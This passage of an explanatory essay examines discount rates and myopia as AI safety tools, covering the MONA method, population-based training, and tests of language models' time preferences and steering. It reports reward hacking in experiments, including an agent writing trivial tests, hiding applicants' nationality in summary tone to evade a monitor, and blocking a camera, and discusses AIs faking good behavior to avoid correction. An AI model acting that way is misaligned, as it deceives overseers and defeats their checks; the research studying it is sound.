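in total, whatever the agent might achieve. A deadline could remove even that. The agent also has no reason to make itself more patient, because a more patient version would deliver less of what it wants now. Supporters mostly suggest such a design for prototypes, with a half-life that designers would lengthen as they came to trust the agent.

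### Where a short horizon fails

Some harmful plans bring reward quickly. An agent with a half-life of one hour can still profit from a theft that takes ten minutes. It can also build up power gradually if the gain from each step outweighs the discounting. If invested resources grow by a fraction g per step, investing beats spending when γ(1 + g) is above 1, which at γ = 0.65 per hour means growth of more than about 54% an hour. Few ordinary investments grow that fast, though a program that copies itself onto other computers might. An agent that gains power as a by-product of earning reward can do so at any discount rate. A still higher rate would rule out more harmful plans, but also more useful work.

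A discount also fails to deter plans that the agent can start without giving anything up. The takeover worth 0.0002 paperclips is worth less than 10 paperclips now, but it is better than nothing, so an agent with a spare moment may as well begin. A deadline or γ = 0 removes this reason to begin, but gives the agent no reason to hold back.

For any γ above 0, some reward is large enough to outweigh the delay. An agent might pursue a one-in-a-million chance of creating an unimaginably large number of paperclips, even if it had to wait 100 half-lives. Discounting alone can't prevent this, but discounting combined with a cap on reward can. The drawback is that the agent then has no reason to do better than the cap allows.

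Agents that build other agents are harder to make safe with a high discount rate. Suppose a short-sighted agent writes the code for a new AI system, and its reward depends on how the system behaves in its first five minutes. The agent has no reason to care whether the system then pursues a plan lasting decades. It isn't trying to build something dangerous, but its own high discount rate doesn't make the new system's rate high. Designers could keep short-sighted agents away from AI development or inspect everything they build for long-term risks, but then the safety would come from those measures rather than from the discount rate.

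Much useful work also needs patience, a trade-off Thornley identified. At γ = 0.65 per hour, a reward at the end of an eight-hour working day has 3% of its full weight. Using the steep rate only for prototypes avoids part of this problem, but then the designer is testing an agent that nobody intends to use. As the designer lengthens the half-life, more plans become worthwhile to the agent, and the earlier tests give no evidence about whether it will resist them. The designer can learn that a prototype has bad goals if it steals paperclips, but learns much less about its goals if it behaves well.

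Even γ = 0 may not produce short-sighted choices. In the button example, an agent may reason that its earlier versions think as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, rather than the 0 it would probably get by refraining. So it refrains, without giving any weight to later rewards. Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose each press after step 1,000 also takes away 10 points. An agent that thinks it is more than 10% likely to be past step 1,000 expects a net loss from pressing. *Open Problems with Myopia* applies this to an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use.

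The post's suggested remedy is a "dumb decision theory" that ignores such reasoning, though an agent might have reason to change itself if it expected to do better without that theory. One commenter argued that standard training methods already push agents toward the selfish choice in many of these situations, as long as the situations come up in training. That makes the first problem less worrying than the second, because training can't easily remove an agent's uncertainty about where it is.

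A strictly myopic agent could also have "don't press the button" as its immediate goal. Pitis's result about reward functions applies to behavior a designer would hate as well as to ideal behavior, so we can predict little about what an agent will do from γ = 0 unless we also know its reward.

Some critics think it is very hard to keep long-term planning out of a capable system. To predict where a rock will be in a second, an agent needs the concept of a lasting object, which works just as well for predicting where the rock will be in a year. On this view, a system that is good at making things happen will learn to think about the long run, and will probably come to care about it. Defenders reply that an agent can know that the rock will last without caring, just as many clever people are short-sighted. This shows that a capable, short-sighted agent is possible, but it doesn't answer the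 critics' main worry that such agents are rare and that nobody knows how to make one reliably, since even myopic training can yield agents that aren't myopic.

### Harm that arrives late

A high discount rate weakens an agent's reasons to avoid delayed harm just as much as its reasons to seek delayed gains. If a plan produces a few paperclips today and destroys the world tomorrow, a strictly myopic agent will carry it out. Much milder settings have similar effects over longer periods. In Saklakov's model, an agent with γ = 0.99 per day and a 1% daily chance of shutdown would pay at most 49 days of reward to stay on, which seems reassuringly low. Here is how the same agent weighs harm:

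| Delay before the harm | Weight at γ = 0.99 per day | Weight at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| 1 year | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 5 years | 10⁻⁸ | 0.90 |
| 10 years | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.82 |

Suppose this agent runs a chemical plant and can save $1 today with a disposal method that will cause a quadrillion dollars of damage in ten years. It values that damage at about 12 cents today, so it chooses the cheaper method.

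Economists have studied a version of this problem in fisheries and wildlife. The classic treatment is Clark (1973), *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*. A fish population is like an investment, because the fish that an owner leaves in the sea breed. If the owner's discount rate is higher than the population's maximum growth rate, it may pay to catch every fish now.

Take a stock of 1,000 tonnes that grows by 5% a year, and assume that the price is constant and that fishing costs nothing. The owner can sell the whole stock at once or take 50 tonnes a year forever, starting next year. The yearly catch is worth

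50γ / (1 − γ) tonnes today,

where γ is the discount factor per year. This exceeds 1,000 only when γ is above 1/1.05, or about 0.952. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the yearly catch is worth about 2,475 tonnes, so the owner conserves the fish. An agent with γ = 0.99 per day has a yearly factor of only 0.026, so it values an endless supply of fish at 1.3 tonnes and empties the sea. It would spare the stock only if the fish multiplied 39-fold each year.

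An agent leaves the fish alone when γ(1 + g) > 1, which is also the condition under which it invests in gaining power. If a designer raises the discount rate until gaining power is no longer worthwhile, the agent will also stop maintaining anything that grows more slowly than power does.

The rule can fail in more realistic models. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Lee and Pannu, 1979) treats the benefit of a harvest as a nonlinear function of its size. In that model, extinction is optimal at a high interest rate only if the initial stock is small. If the last fish are expensive enough to catch, conservation can be optimal even when the discount rate exceeds the growth rate at every stock size.

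However, a low discount rate does not guarantee conservation. Some populations die out once they fall below a minimum size. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, shows that a sole owner of such a population profits from its extinction at any discount rate if the initial stock is small enough. If a designer wants an agent to preserve a species, a rule against exterminating it is more reliable than any choice of γ.

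### Feedback that stops too soon

An AI system can also neglect later harm because nobody includes it in the reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies or their choices between two replies. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that this training favors what satisfies users in the moment over what is good for them later. For example, a chatbot that always agrees with its user may earn high ratings while making the user less willing to repair a quarrel with a friend. They also cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists' early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise.

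The "myopia" in the paper's title is in the feedback, not in a discount factor. Developers commonly train language models with γ = 1, which gives full weight to every reward within a response. If a user's loss of skill over the following year never enters the reward, no choice of γ can make the model take it into account.

Collecting feedback for longer isn't enough either. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Platforms first optimized them for clicks and later for "long-term value", but they usually measured that value by whether people kept coming back, which can reward addiction. The evidence that AI causes the harms they list is uneven, and they stress that changes over months are difficult to trace to a particular model behavior. But their distinction between immediate satisfaction and later well-being doesn't depend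 on how common those harms are.

### Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval

If feedback and optimization can look ahead by different amounts, a designer can make the optimization short-sighted and the feedback far-sighted. *MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposes this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

They target reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly by doing something its designers wouldn't want. In a *multi-step* hack, at least two steps are each necessary for the high score. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then exploit the lack of measurement. Such hacks can be hard for people to spot because each step may look harmless.

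Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for the whole return that follows it. MONA reinforces an action only for

immediate reward + approval,

which is the same as using γ = 0 with an extra term in the reward. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. In practice, developers can let the agent act through a whole episode, cut the recording into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and train on each step separately.

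Suppose a coding agent can tidy up a program, which loses it 1 point now and will save 10 points of work later. With γ = 0 and no approval, it never tidies up. If an overseer foresees the saving and adds 10 points of approval, tidying up earns 9 points now. Suppose the agent could also make an odd change to a log file that loses it 1 point now and would let it corrupt its own scores tomorrow, for a gain of 50. An overseer who sees no use in the change gives it no approval, so the change earns −1 and the agent doesn't learn to make it, even if the overseer never notices that it would allow the tampering.

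Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a diagram of what influences what. When an ordinary agent acts, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about the current step, but it has no incentive to prepare tricks for later steps.

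### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings they designed to contain a multi-step hack. In the two settings that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in how they passed rewards between steps.

In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The code's score was mainly the share of those tests it passed, with a penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

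After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent saw.

The second setting involved invented loan applications. The model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

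0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt burden as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary stressed how little money was left over. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They suspect it did so because earlier training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly, not because of the penalty.

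The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 4 by 4 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, which is meant to limit the agent to one box. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Here the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent optimized. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it pushed in one box as intended. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera.

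Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from the data that the MONA researchers released for neural-network agents:

| Training | Blocks the camera and hacks the reward | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |

MONA also cured agents that started out hacking every time, so it does more than steer an agent away from discovering the hack.

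These results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but not that it would work on a hard task. The language-model settings had only two steps, and the researchers built the hacks into them. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a program that had already solved the task perfectly. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, though even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to finish the task.

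### What MONA costs

The safety depends on how overseers decide what to approve. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. Hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. An overseer who relies on a prediction market could face the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without anyone mentioning that the score was undeserved. If overseers wait for the real outcome and base their approval on it, they have recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

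MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make steps small enough that overseers can judge each one well and no single step can do unacceptable damage. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable agent.

A horizon of several steps is a possible compromise. In a version of Camera Dropbox where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe when the hack took more work. But designers won't usually know how many steps the shortest hack takes. A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

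The largest drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that its overseers can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems that existed when they wrote, whose hacks people could still mostly detect and fix. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the agent can still carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can recognize and forecast their benefits.

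Overseers can't inspect every step of a long training run, so developers would probably have to train a model to give the approval. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two classifiers, one predicting whether a step belongs to intended behavior and the other whether it belongs to a hack. The approval was the difference between their predictions. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has learned so little may not have learned how to hack either, so the result doesn't establish whether learned approval is safe.

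### Moving the discount rate into the approval

MONA separates how much later outcomes matter from how far ahead the training process optimizes, two quantities that γ usually combines. They correspond to Jiang and colleagues' evaluation factor γₑ and guidance factor γ. MONA sets the guidance factor to 0 and leaves γₑ to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the one-step agent can in principle behave optimally over the whole task. It does so if the approval equals the value of acting as well as possible from the next state onward. Pitis's formula gives the same reward for γ = 0, with the same drawback that the designer would need to have solved the problem already. With a less perfect overseer, whose approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onward, the agent still does at least as well as the expert.

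Suppose the pesticide in the farm example earns 10 points now but contaminates the neighbors' wells in 20 years, which is as bad as losing 100 points at that time. An agent with γ = 0.99 per day gives the harm a weight of about 10⁻³² and uses the pesticide. An overseer who discounts at 0.5% a year, the economists' median pure time preference, gives the harm a weight of 0.90 and subtracts 90 points of approval. The pesticide then scores −80, so even an agent with γ = 0 avoids it. Unless the overseer approves of steps that keep the agent running, the overseer's low rate also gives this agent no reason to preserve itself, because it gains nothing from later rewards.

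The designer can therefore choose the rate used in the approval on ethical grounds and the training horizon on safety grounds. This works only if the overseers foresee the harm and actually apply the rate. If they rate the farm agent by how pleased the owner is with this year's crop, the contamination will not affect their ratings. The same problem arises with the chatbots that Denton and colleagues describe.

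## Whether a trained agent adopts the rate its designers set

A trained agent may discount the future at a different rate from the one its designers chose. They set the matching discount factor, γ, in the training program, but γ affects the agent only through the behavior that training reinforces.

| Quantity | What fixes it | Example: a chatbot trained on ratings of single replies |
|---|---|---|
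| γ in the training algorithm | The designer's setting | 1 |
| Span over which training rewards behavior | The length of an episode, and how far ahead the raters look | One reply, or longer if raters consider what may follow from it |
| Time preference the finished system acts on | Whatever the system learned | Unknown until someone measures it |

Even within an episode, training may not determine a rate. Suppose every choice in training is between 10 points now and 20 points ten steps later. Waiting is better at any γ above (1/2)^(1/10), or about 0.933, so γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 reinforce the same choices. Suppose the trained agent then has to choose between 10 points now and 20 points after 50 steps. The later reward is worth 1.5 points at γ = 0.95 and 12.1 at γ = 0.99, so the two rates favor different choices, and training has not taught the agent which to make.

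γ has no effect beyond the end of the episode, because later rewards never enter the return. An agent that earns points for coins collected before evening could learn the goal of getting coins by evening, or the goal of getting coins at any time. Both goals produce the same behavior in training. The behavior differs only when the agent can do something today that brings in coins tomorrow, which happens only after training. Krakovna and Kramar's swapped rewards rely on the same kind of gap in the training record.

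### How short training can produce long horizons

*Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether AI systems might fake good behavior in training to gain power later, defines an episode as the period over which training actively penalizes a model for failing to optimize. This period can be shorter than the task. A task may run for six months, but if the training updates respond only to what happens within ten minutes of each action, the model is under direct pressure to care about only those ten minutes.

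By this definition, training doesn't directly push a model to care about what happens after the episode, but it doesn't necessarily discourage such concern either. A longer-term goal can survive training if the model scores equally well with it, and a model with such a goal might score well on purpose so that its developers don't change it.

Feedback that arrives quickly can also teach long-term goals. *Scheming AIs* considers overseers who judge a model's decisions by their likely effect on long-term profit. If the overseers judge these effects well enough, the model may earn the most reward by really pursuing long-term profit. MONA depends on far-sighted approval of this kind. Its one-step training removes the incentive to set up later rewards, but the agent could still come to care about the outcomes its overseers had in mind.

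A third route is selection between agents. Developers may train several agents with γ = 0 and then keep those that perform best, in which case the choice of survivors can favor far-sighted behavior that no single update would reinforce. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

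| | Previous action was *defect* | Previous action was *cooperate* |
|---|---|---|
| *Defect* now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Cooperate* now | −1 | 0 |

Cooperating always loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should defect every time. When Krueger and colleagues trained agents with γ = 0 and an ordinary learning algorithm, the agents almost always defected, as intended.

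The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. Every few steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to the copies' settings. The rewards were unchanged and each learner still had γ = 0, but the learners often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A learner that happens to cooperate collects the benefit one step later, so it scores well and gets copied.

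Surprisingly, this happened even when agents were replaced after every step, so that selection depended on only one reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because cooperation is correlated from one step to the next. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably now receiving the reward for that.

They checked this explanation by removing the selection and using Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Again γ was 0, and the agent couldn't see its previous action and acted at random a tenth of the time. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating after any given previous action. But during a spell of defecting, most defections follow another defection and earn −0.5, while during a spell of cooperating,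 most cooperations follow another cooperation and earn 0. The two estimates therefore stayed close together, and the agent never learned that defecting was better. It reached much the same result as the agent in the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, but through biased averages rather than by reasoning about its earlier versions.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that some other learner benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although it still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and replacement after every step. The remedy did not work well in their simulated news service, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and affected which kinds of users came back. There, population-based training made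 the recommender accurate sooner and also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster.

These systems were very simple. In the prisoner's dilemma with population-based training, the whole policy was one number, the chance of defecting. The experiment proves that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a large network. Companies that build language models also use selection, training many versions and releasing the ones that do best on their tests. If a company chose between versions by how many users were still subscribed after three months, it would be selecting for effects three months ahead, even if every training update concerned a single reply.

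### Asking language models about money

If γ doesn't determine a system's time preference, we have to measure that preference. The easiest way with a language model is to ask it the questions psychologists ask people. When researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, its choices fit a hyperbolic curve closely but fit a constant discount rate badly. The main analysis excluded models whose answers formed no consistent curve.

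Some models give answers that no discount rate could explain. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues offered models a smaller sum sooner or a larger sum later, varying both the delay and the extra payment. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, accepted a longer wait for less extra money than a shorter one. The larger Qwen3-8B required more money for longer waits, as is normal, though it discounted very little over short delays. These models reasoned before answering, which made their choices more consistent across the paper's other tests of rationality.

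In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists use to estimate k, the steepness of a hyperbolic discount curve. On such a curve, a reward delayed by 1/k days is worth half as much as the same reward today. A typical item offers a choice between $31 today and $85 in a week.

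| Respondent and method | k per day | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| People in a comparison group, questionnaire | 0.013 | 77 days |
| People with heroin addiction, questionnaire | 0.025 | 40 days |
| Qwen3-4B, adjusting the later sum (median) | 0.018 | 56 days |

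All of these models are several times more patient than people when measured by the questionnaire. The last row comes from a second method, in which Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeatedly changed the later sum until the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B came out about seven times less patient by this method than by the questionnaire, and slightly less patient than people. Its implied k also varied widely between items, with a maximum of 0.657.

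Letting the models reason before answering produced odder results. Qwen3-4B turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, reasoning that money now is useful for immediate needs. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer as a person with heroin addiction, it chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, explaining that waiting might help with impulse control. Under any discount curve with positive rates, it is better to take the same sum sooner. The model seems to have written what a patient in recovery might write.

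Another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues had a correct answer. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts about choosing between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays much more in ten years. Many of the prompts stated a time horizon by which the outcome would count. If that horizon is one, two or five years, only the six-month option pays out in time, so a model should choose it however patient it is.

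The model studied most closely, a version of Qwen3-4B, chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. At these horizons it almost always picked whichever option came first, so the even split doesn't show that it found the options nearly equal. Swapping the order reversed its answer in at least 94% of cases. The leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time.

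Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models succeeded through a crude rule. Their evidence is that the models chose the short-term option at every horizon below ten years and switched abruptly at ten, but a model that understood the question perfectly would do the same, because ten years is the first horizon at which the larger sum arrives in time. The order of the options began to affect the smaller Claude models' choices at horizons of 20 and 50 years, which is better evidence for a crude rule.

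The order of the options also distorts measurements of patience when the prompt gives no horizon:

| Model | Chose the ten-year sum when it came second | When it came first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depends mostly on the layout of the question, though from the average alone we might think it has a mild preference for the long term.

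### What the answers leave open

Even a steady answer may not reveal how much a model cares about the future. GPT-5.4's answers did respond to the size of the reward. It chose $100,000 at ten years over $20,000 at six months 62.5% of the time, and it always chose the ten-year option when that paid $300,000 or more. Waiting for $100,000 amounts to a return of about 17% a year, and waiting for $300,000 amounts to about 29%. These answers suggest a rate somewhere around 17%, but that rate may reflect what the money could earn elsewhere.

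The money also often belongs to somebody else. A model that recommends taking $100 today may have assumed that the user has rent to pay. Its answer then reflects a judgment about the user's circumstances, like the physical-therapy app's model of an impatient patient, and doesn't show what the model itself would pursue over a long task. A model can also repeat what sensible people say about saving, learned from its training text, without this affecting how it runs a business for a month.

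### Waiting for a marshmallow

A few experiments make a model act over many steps instead of stating a preference. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either wait or claim a reward of 1, which ended the run. Agents that waited to the end received 2. Eight older models waited to the end in 82% of 84,540 runs.

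For an agent with a constant discount factor, waiting is worthwhile at the start if γ is above (1/2)^(1/20), or about 0.966. This threshold falls as the end approaches, reaching 0.871 with five steps left, so an agent patient enough to wait at the first step should wait at every later one. The same is true of a hyperbolic discounter. Yet only 6.2% of agents claimed the reward at the first opportunity, whereas 17.6% had claimed it by the end, so roughly two thirds of those that claimed it had already chosen to wait at least once. A fixed discount curve can't produce this pattern, but a small chance of choosing differently at each of the 20 steps could.

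The prompt had a large effect. Compared with agents told they were adults, those told they were children had nearly nine times the odds of giving in at any step, and those told they were elderly had nearly six times the odds. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) also reports a companion test of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which 76% of agents waited. When the researchers removed the descriptions of age and craving, nearly all the agents waited.

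The "minutes" in these tests were only words in a message, and waiting took no longer than giving 20 answers. An agent had little reason to claim the smaller reward unless the prompt told it to play a character who would. So the high rate of waiting may only mean that the models recognized that a reward of two is larger than a reward of one.

Prompts can also set the horizon directly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes agents acting as firms that choose how much to produce. The prompt either told them to be short-sighted or asked them to maximize their total over a stated number of rounds. When the prompt didn't mention the number of rounds, the agents behaved as if they were randomly mixing short-sighted and long-term play, and the mixture depended heavily on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each model applies one fixed discount rate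 to every task.

### Running a business

Business simulations come closer to real work. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), Chen, Narasimhan and Liu had agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million, and graded them on their cash at the end. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had any run that ended with more than $1 million. No model matched a simple program that followed fixed rules. Claude Opus 4.7 cut spending early to preserve cash. Impatience could explain this, but so could misjudging which investments would pay off, even in an agent that cared only about its cash on day 500.

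*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 models released by late November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Each model bought produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Every morning began with a new conversation, so the agent knew about earlier days only from the business records and its own notes. In some versions, restaurants that received short deliveries ordered less in the following weeks. The agent could prevent this by buying emergency supplies at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

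This meant accepting a loss now for a benefit weeks later, and most agents handled it badly. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs by nine of the models. In 21.4% of the runs, the agent wrote that customers were ordering less because of its own short deliveries. It wrote this and then protected all its customers within three mornings in only 3.7% of the runs. Grok 4.7 noted the connection in 26 runs but never protected all its customers in that time.

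A high discount rate could explain why an agent doesn't pay for emergency supplies, but it explains the other results less well. Agents wrote down a forecast of demand for a product in 136 cases, and in 79% of those cases they stocked less than 60% of the forecast. In 50 cases that Bansal and colleagues examined, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol responded to severe shortages by writing notes that recommended more stock, but they raised their orders in only eight. An agent too impatient to buy the stock would have had no reason to write the note. When the researchers replayed the runs with the orders recommended in the notes, the business ended the quarter better off by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

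The agents apparently recognized what would help but didn't do it, which is a lack of competence more than a lack of concern. Some of the good behavior may not reflect concern either. By the fourteenth day, GPT-6 Astra was protecting 93.5% of the products it supplied to restaurants, but it may have done so out of general caution. From that day on, none of the nine models reliably increased its protection more when short deliveries drove customers away than when they didn't.

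To separate patience from skill, researchers would need to keep the task the same and change only when its reward arrives. Suppose an agent managing a warehouse makes a repair that pays off in two weeks, but not when the same repair pays off in ten. If it otherwise manages the warehouse equally well in both cases, the difference is good evidence of discounting. To find out whether the agent adopts the designer's γ, researchers would also have to train copies of it with different values of γ, which none of these tests on language models did.

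### Steering a model's time preference

A developer could also change a model's time preference after training. As a language model processes text, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Researchers can look for a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to thinking about the long term, and then shift the numbers in that direction.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B. They took 400 questions and gave each one a short-term and a long-term ending. For a question about planning a project, one ending concerned what the team could deliver in 30 days and the other where it wanted to be in 10 years. At a given layer, they averaged the residual stream over all the long-term endings, did the same for the short-term endings,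 and subtracted:

direction = long-term average − short-term average.

This direction correctly classified 96% of endings to new questions of the same kind, and 77% of endings that did not explicitly mention time. To steer the model, Mráz and Shenk scaled the direction to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added the result to the residual stream as the model generated each word. Positive strengths pushed the model toward the long term and negative ones toward the short term.

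They then tested the model on a task they hadn't used to find the direction. A user has an offer of one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years, and asks which to take. The researchers estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model recommended waiting:

| Strength at layer 40 | Average multiple needed over 12 delays | Share of answers that recommend waiting |
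|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The gap was widest at ten years, where the multiple was more than 56 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering. With short-term steering, the model always recommended the immediate money, even against an offer 100 times as large, which implies a yearly rate of at least 46%. Long-term steering brought the multiple below 1.8, or less than 6% a year. Steering the model just as strongly in a random direction had smaller effects and did not consistently make it more patient or less patient.

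On a travel-planning benchmark, moderate long-term steering raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed, but the strongest setting lowered it. Mráz and Shenk suggest that the model's writing was beginning to lose coherence at that setting. In an earlier test at the same strength, the added vector was between 36% and 63% as long as the residual stream vector.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found similar effects in their smaller Qwen3 model. To locate the relevant parts, they copied the activity of single components from one prompt into another and checked whether the choice changed. Several methods identified the middle and upper layers, especially attention in layer 24. The direction was easiest to read at layer 26, where it distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. The best setting used a strength of 50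 and multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to raise an even chance to 77%. At a strength of 60, the model's output became incoherent.

### Is this the same as setting a rate?

A discount rate of 2% a year fixes the multiple at every delay, such as 1.02 after one year and 1.22 after ten. Steering moves these multiples in the intended direction, and mostly at long delays, as a change of rate should. But a steering strength of 128 doesn't correspond to any particular ρ. When Mráz and Shenk repeated the test with some randomness in the model's answers, the same strength of long-term steering gave an average multiple of 1.10 at layer 32 and 2.36 at layer 44. A designer who wanted 2% a year would have to try different strengths and measure each result, which is the manual tuning that a calculated rate was supposed to replace.

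The direction may also contain more than time preference. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that long-term endings tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention, while short-term ones tend to be more urgent and practical. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered their model toward the long term and asked for advice on a problem at work, it wrote about resilience and shared purpose. A model could adopt that style without giving up anything now for a later benefit. The effect on money questions is evidence that time preference is part of the direction, but neither team tested steered models on long tasks with delayed consequences, like the produce business.

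Mráz and Shenk also didn't compare steering with simply telling the model to think about the long term. That comparison matters because prompts can have large effects. If a few words about an agent's age can multiply its odds of taking the marshmallow by nearly nine, a rate that a developer calibrates with one prompt may not hold with another.
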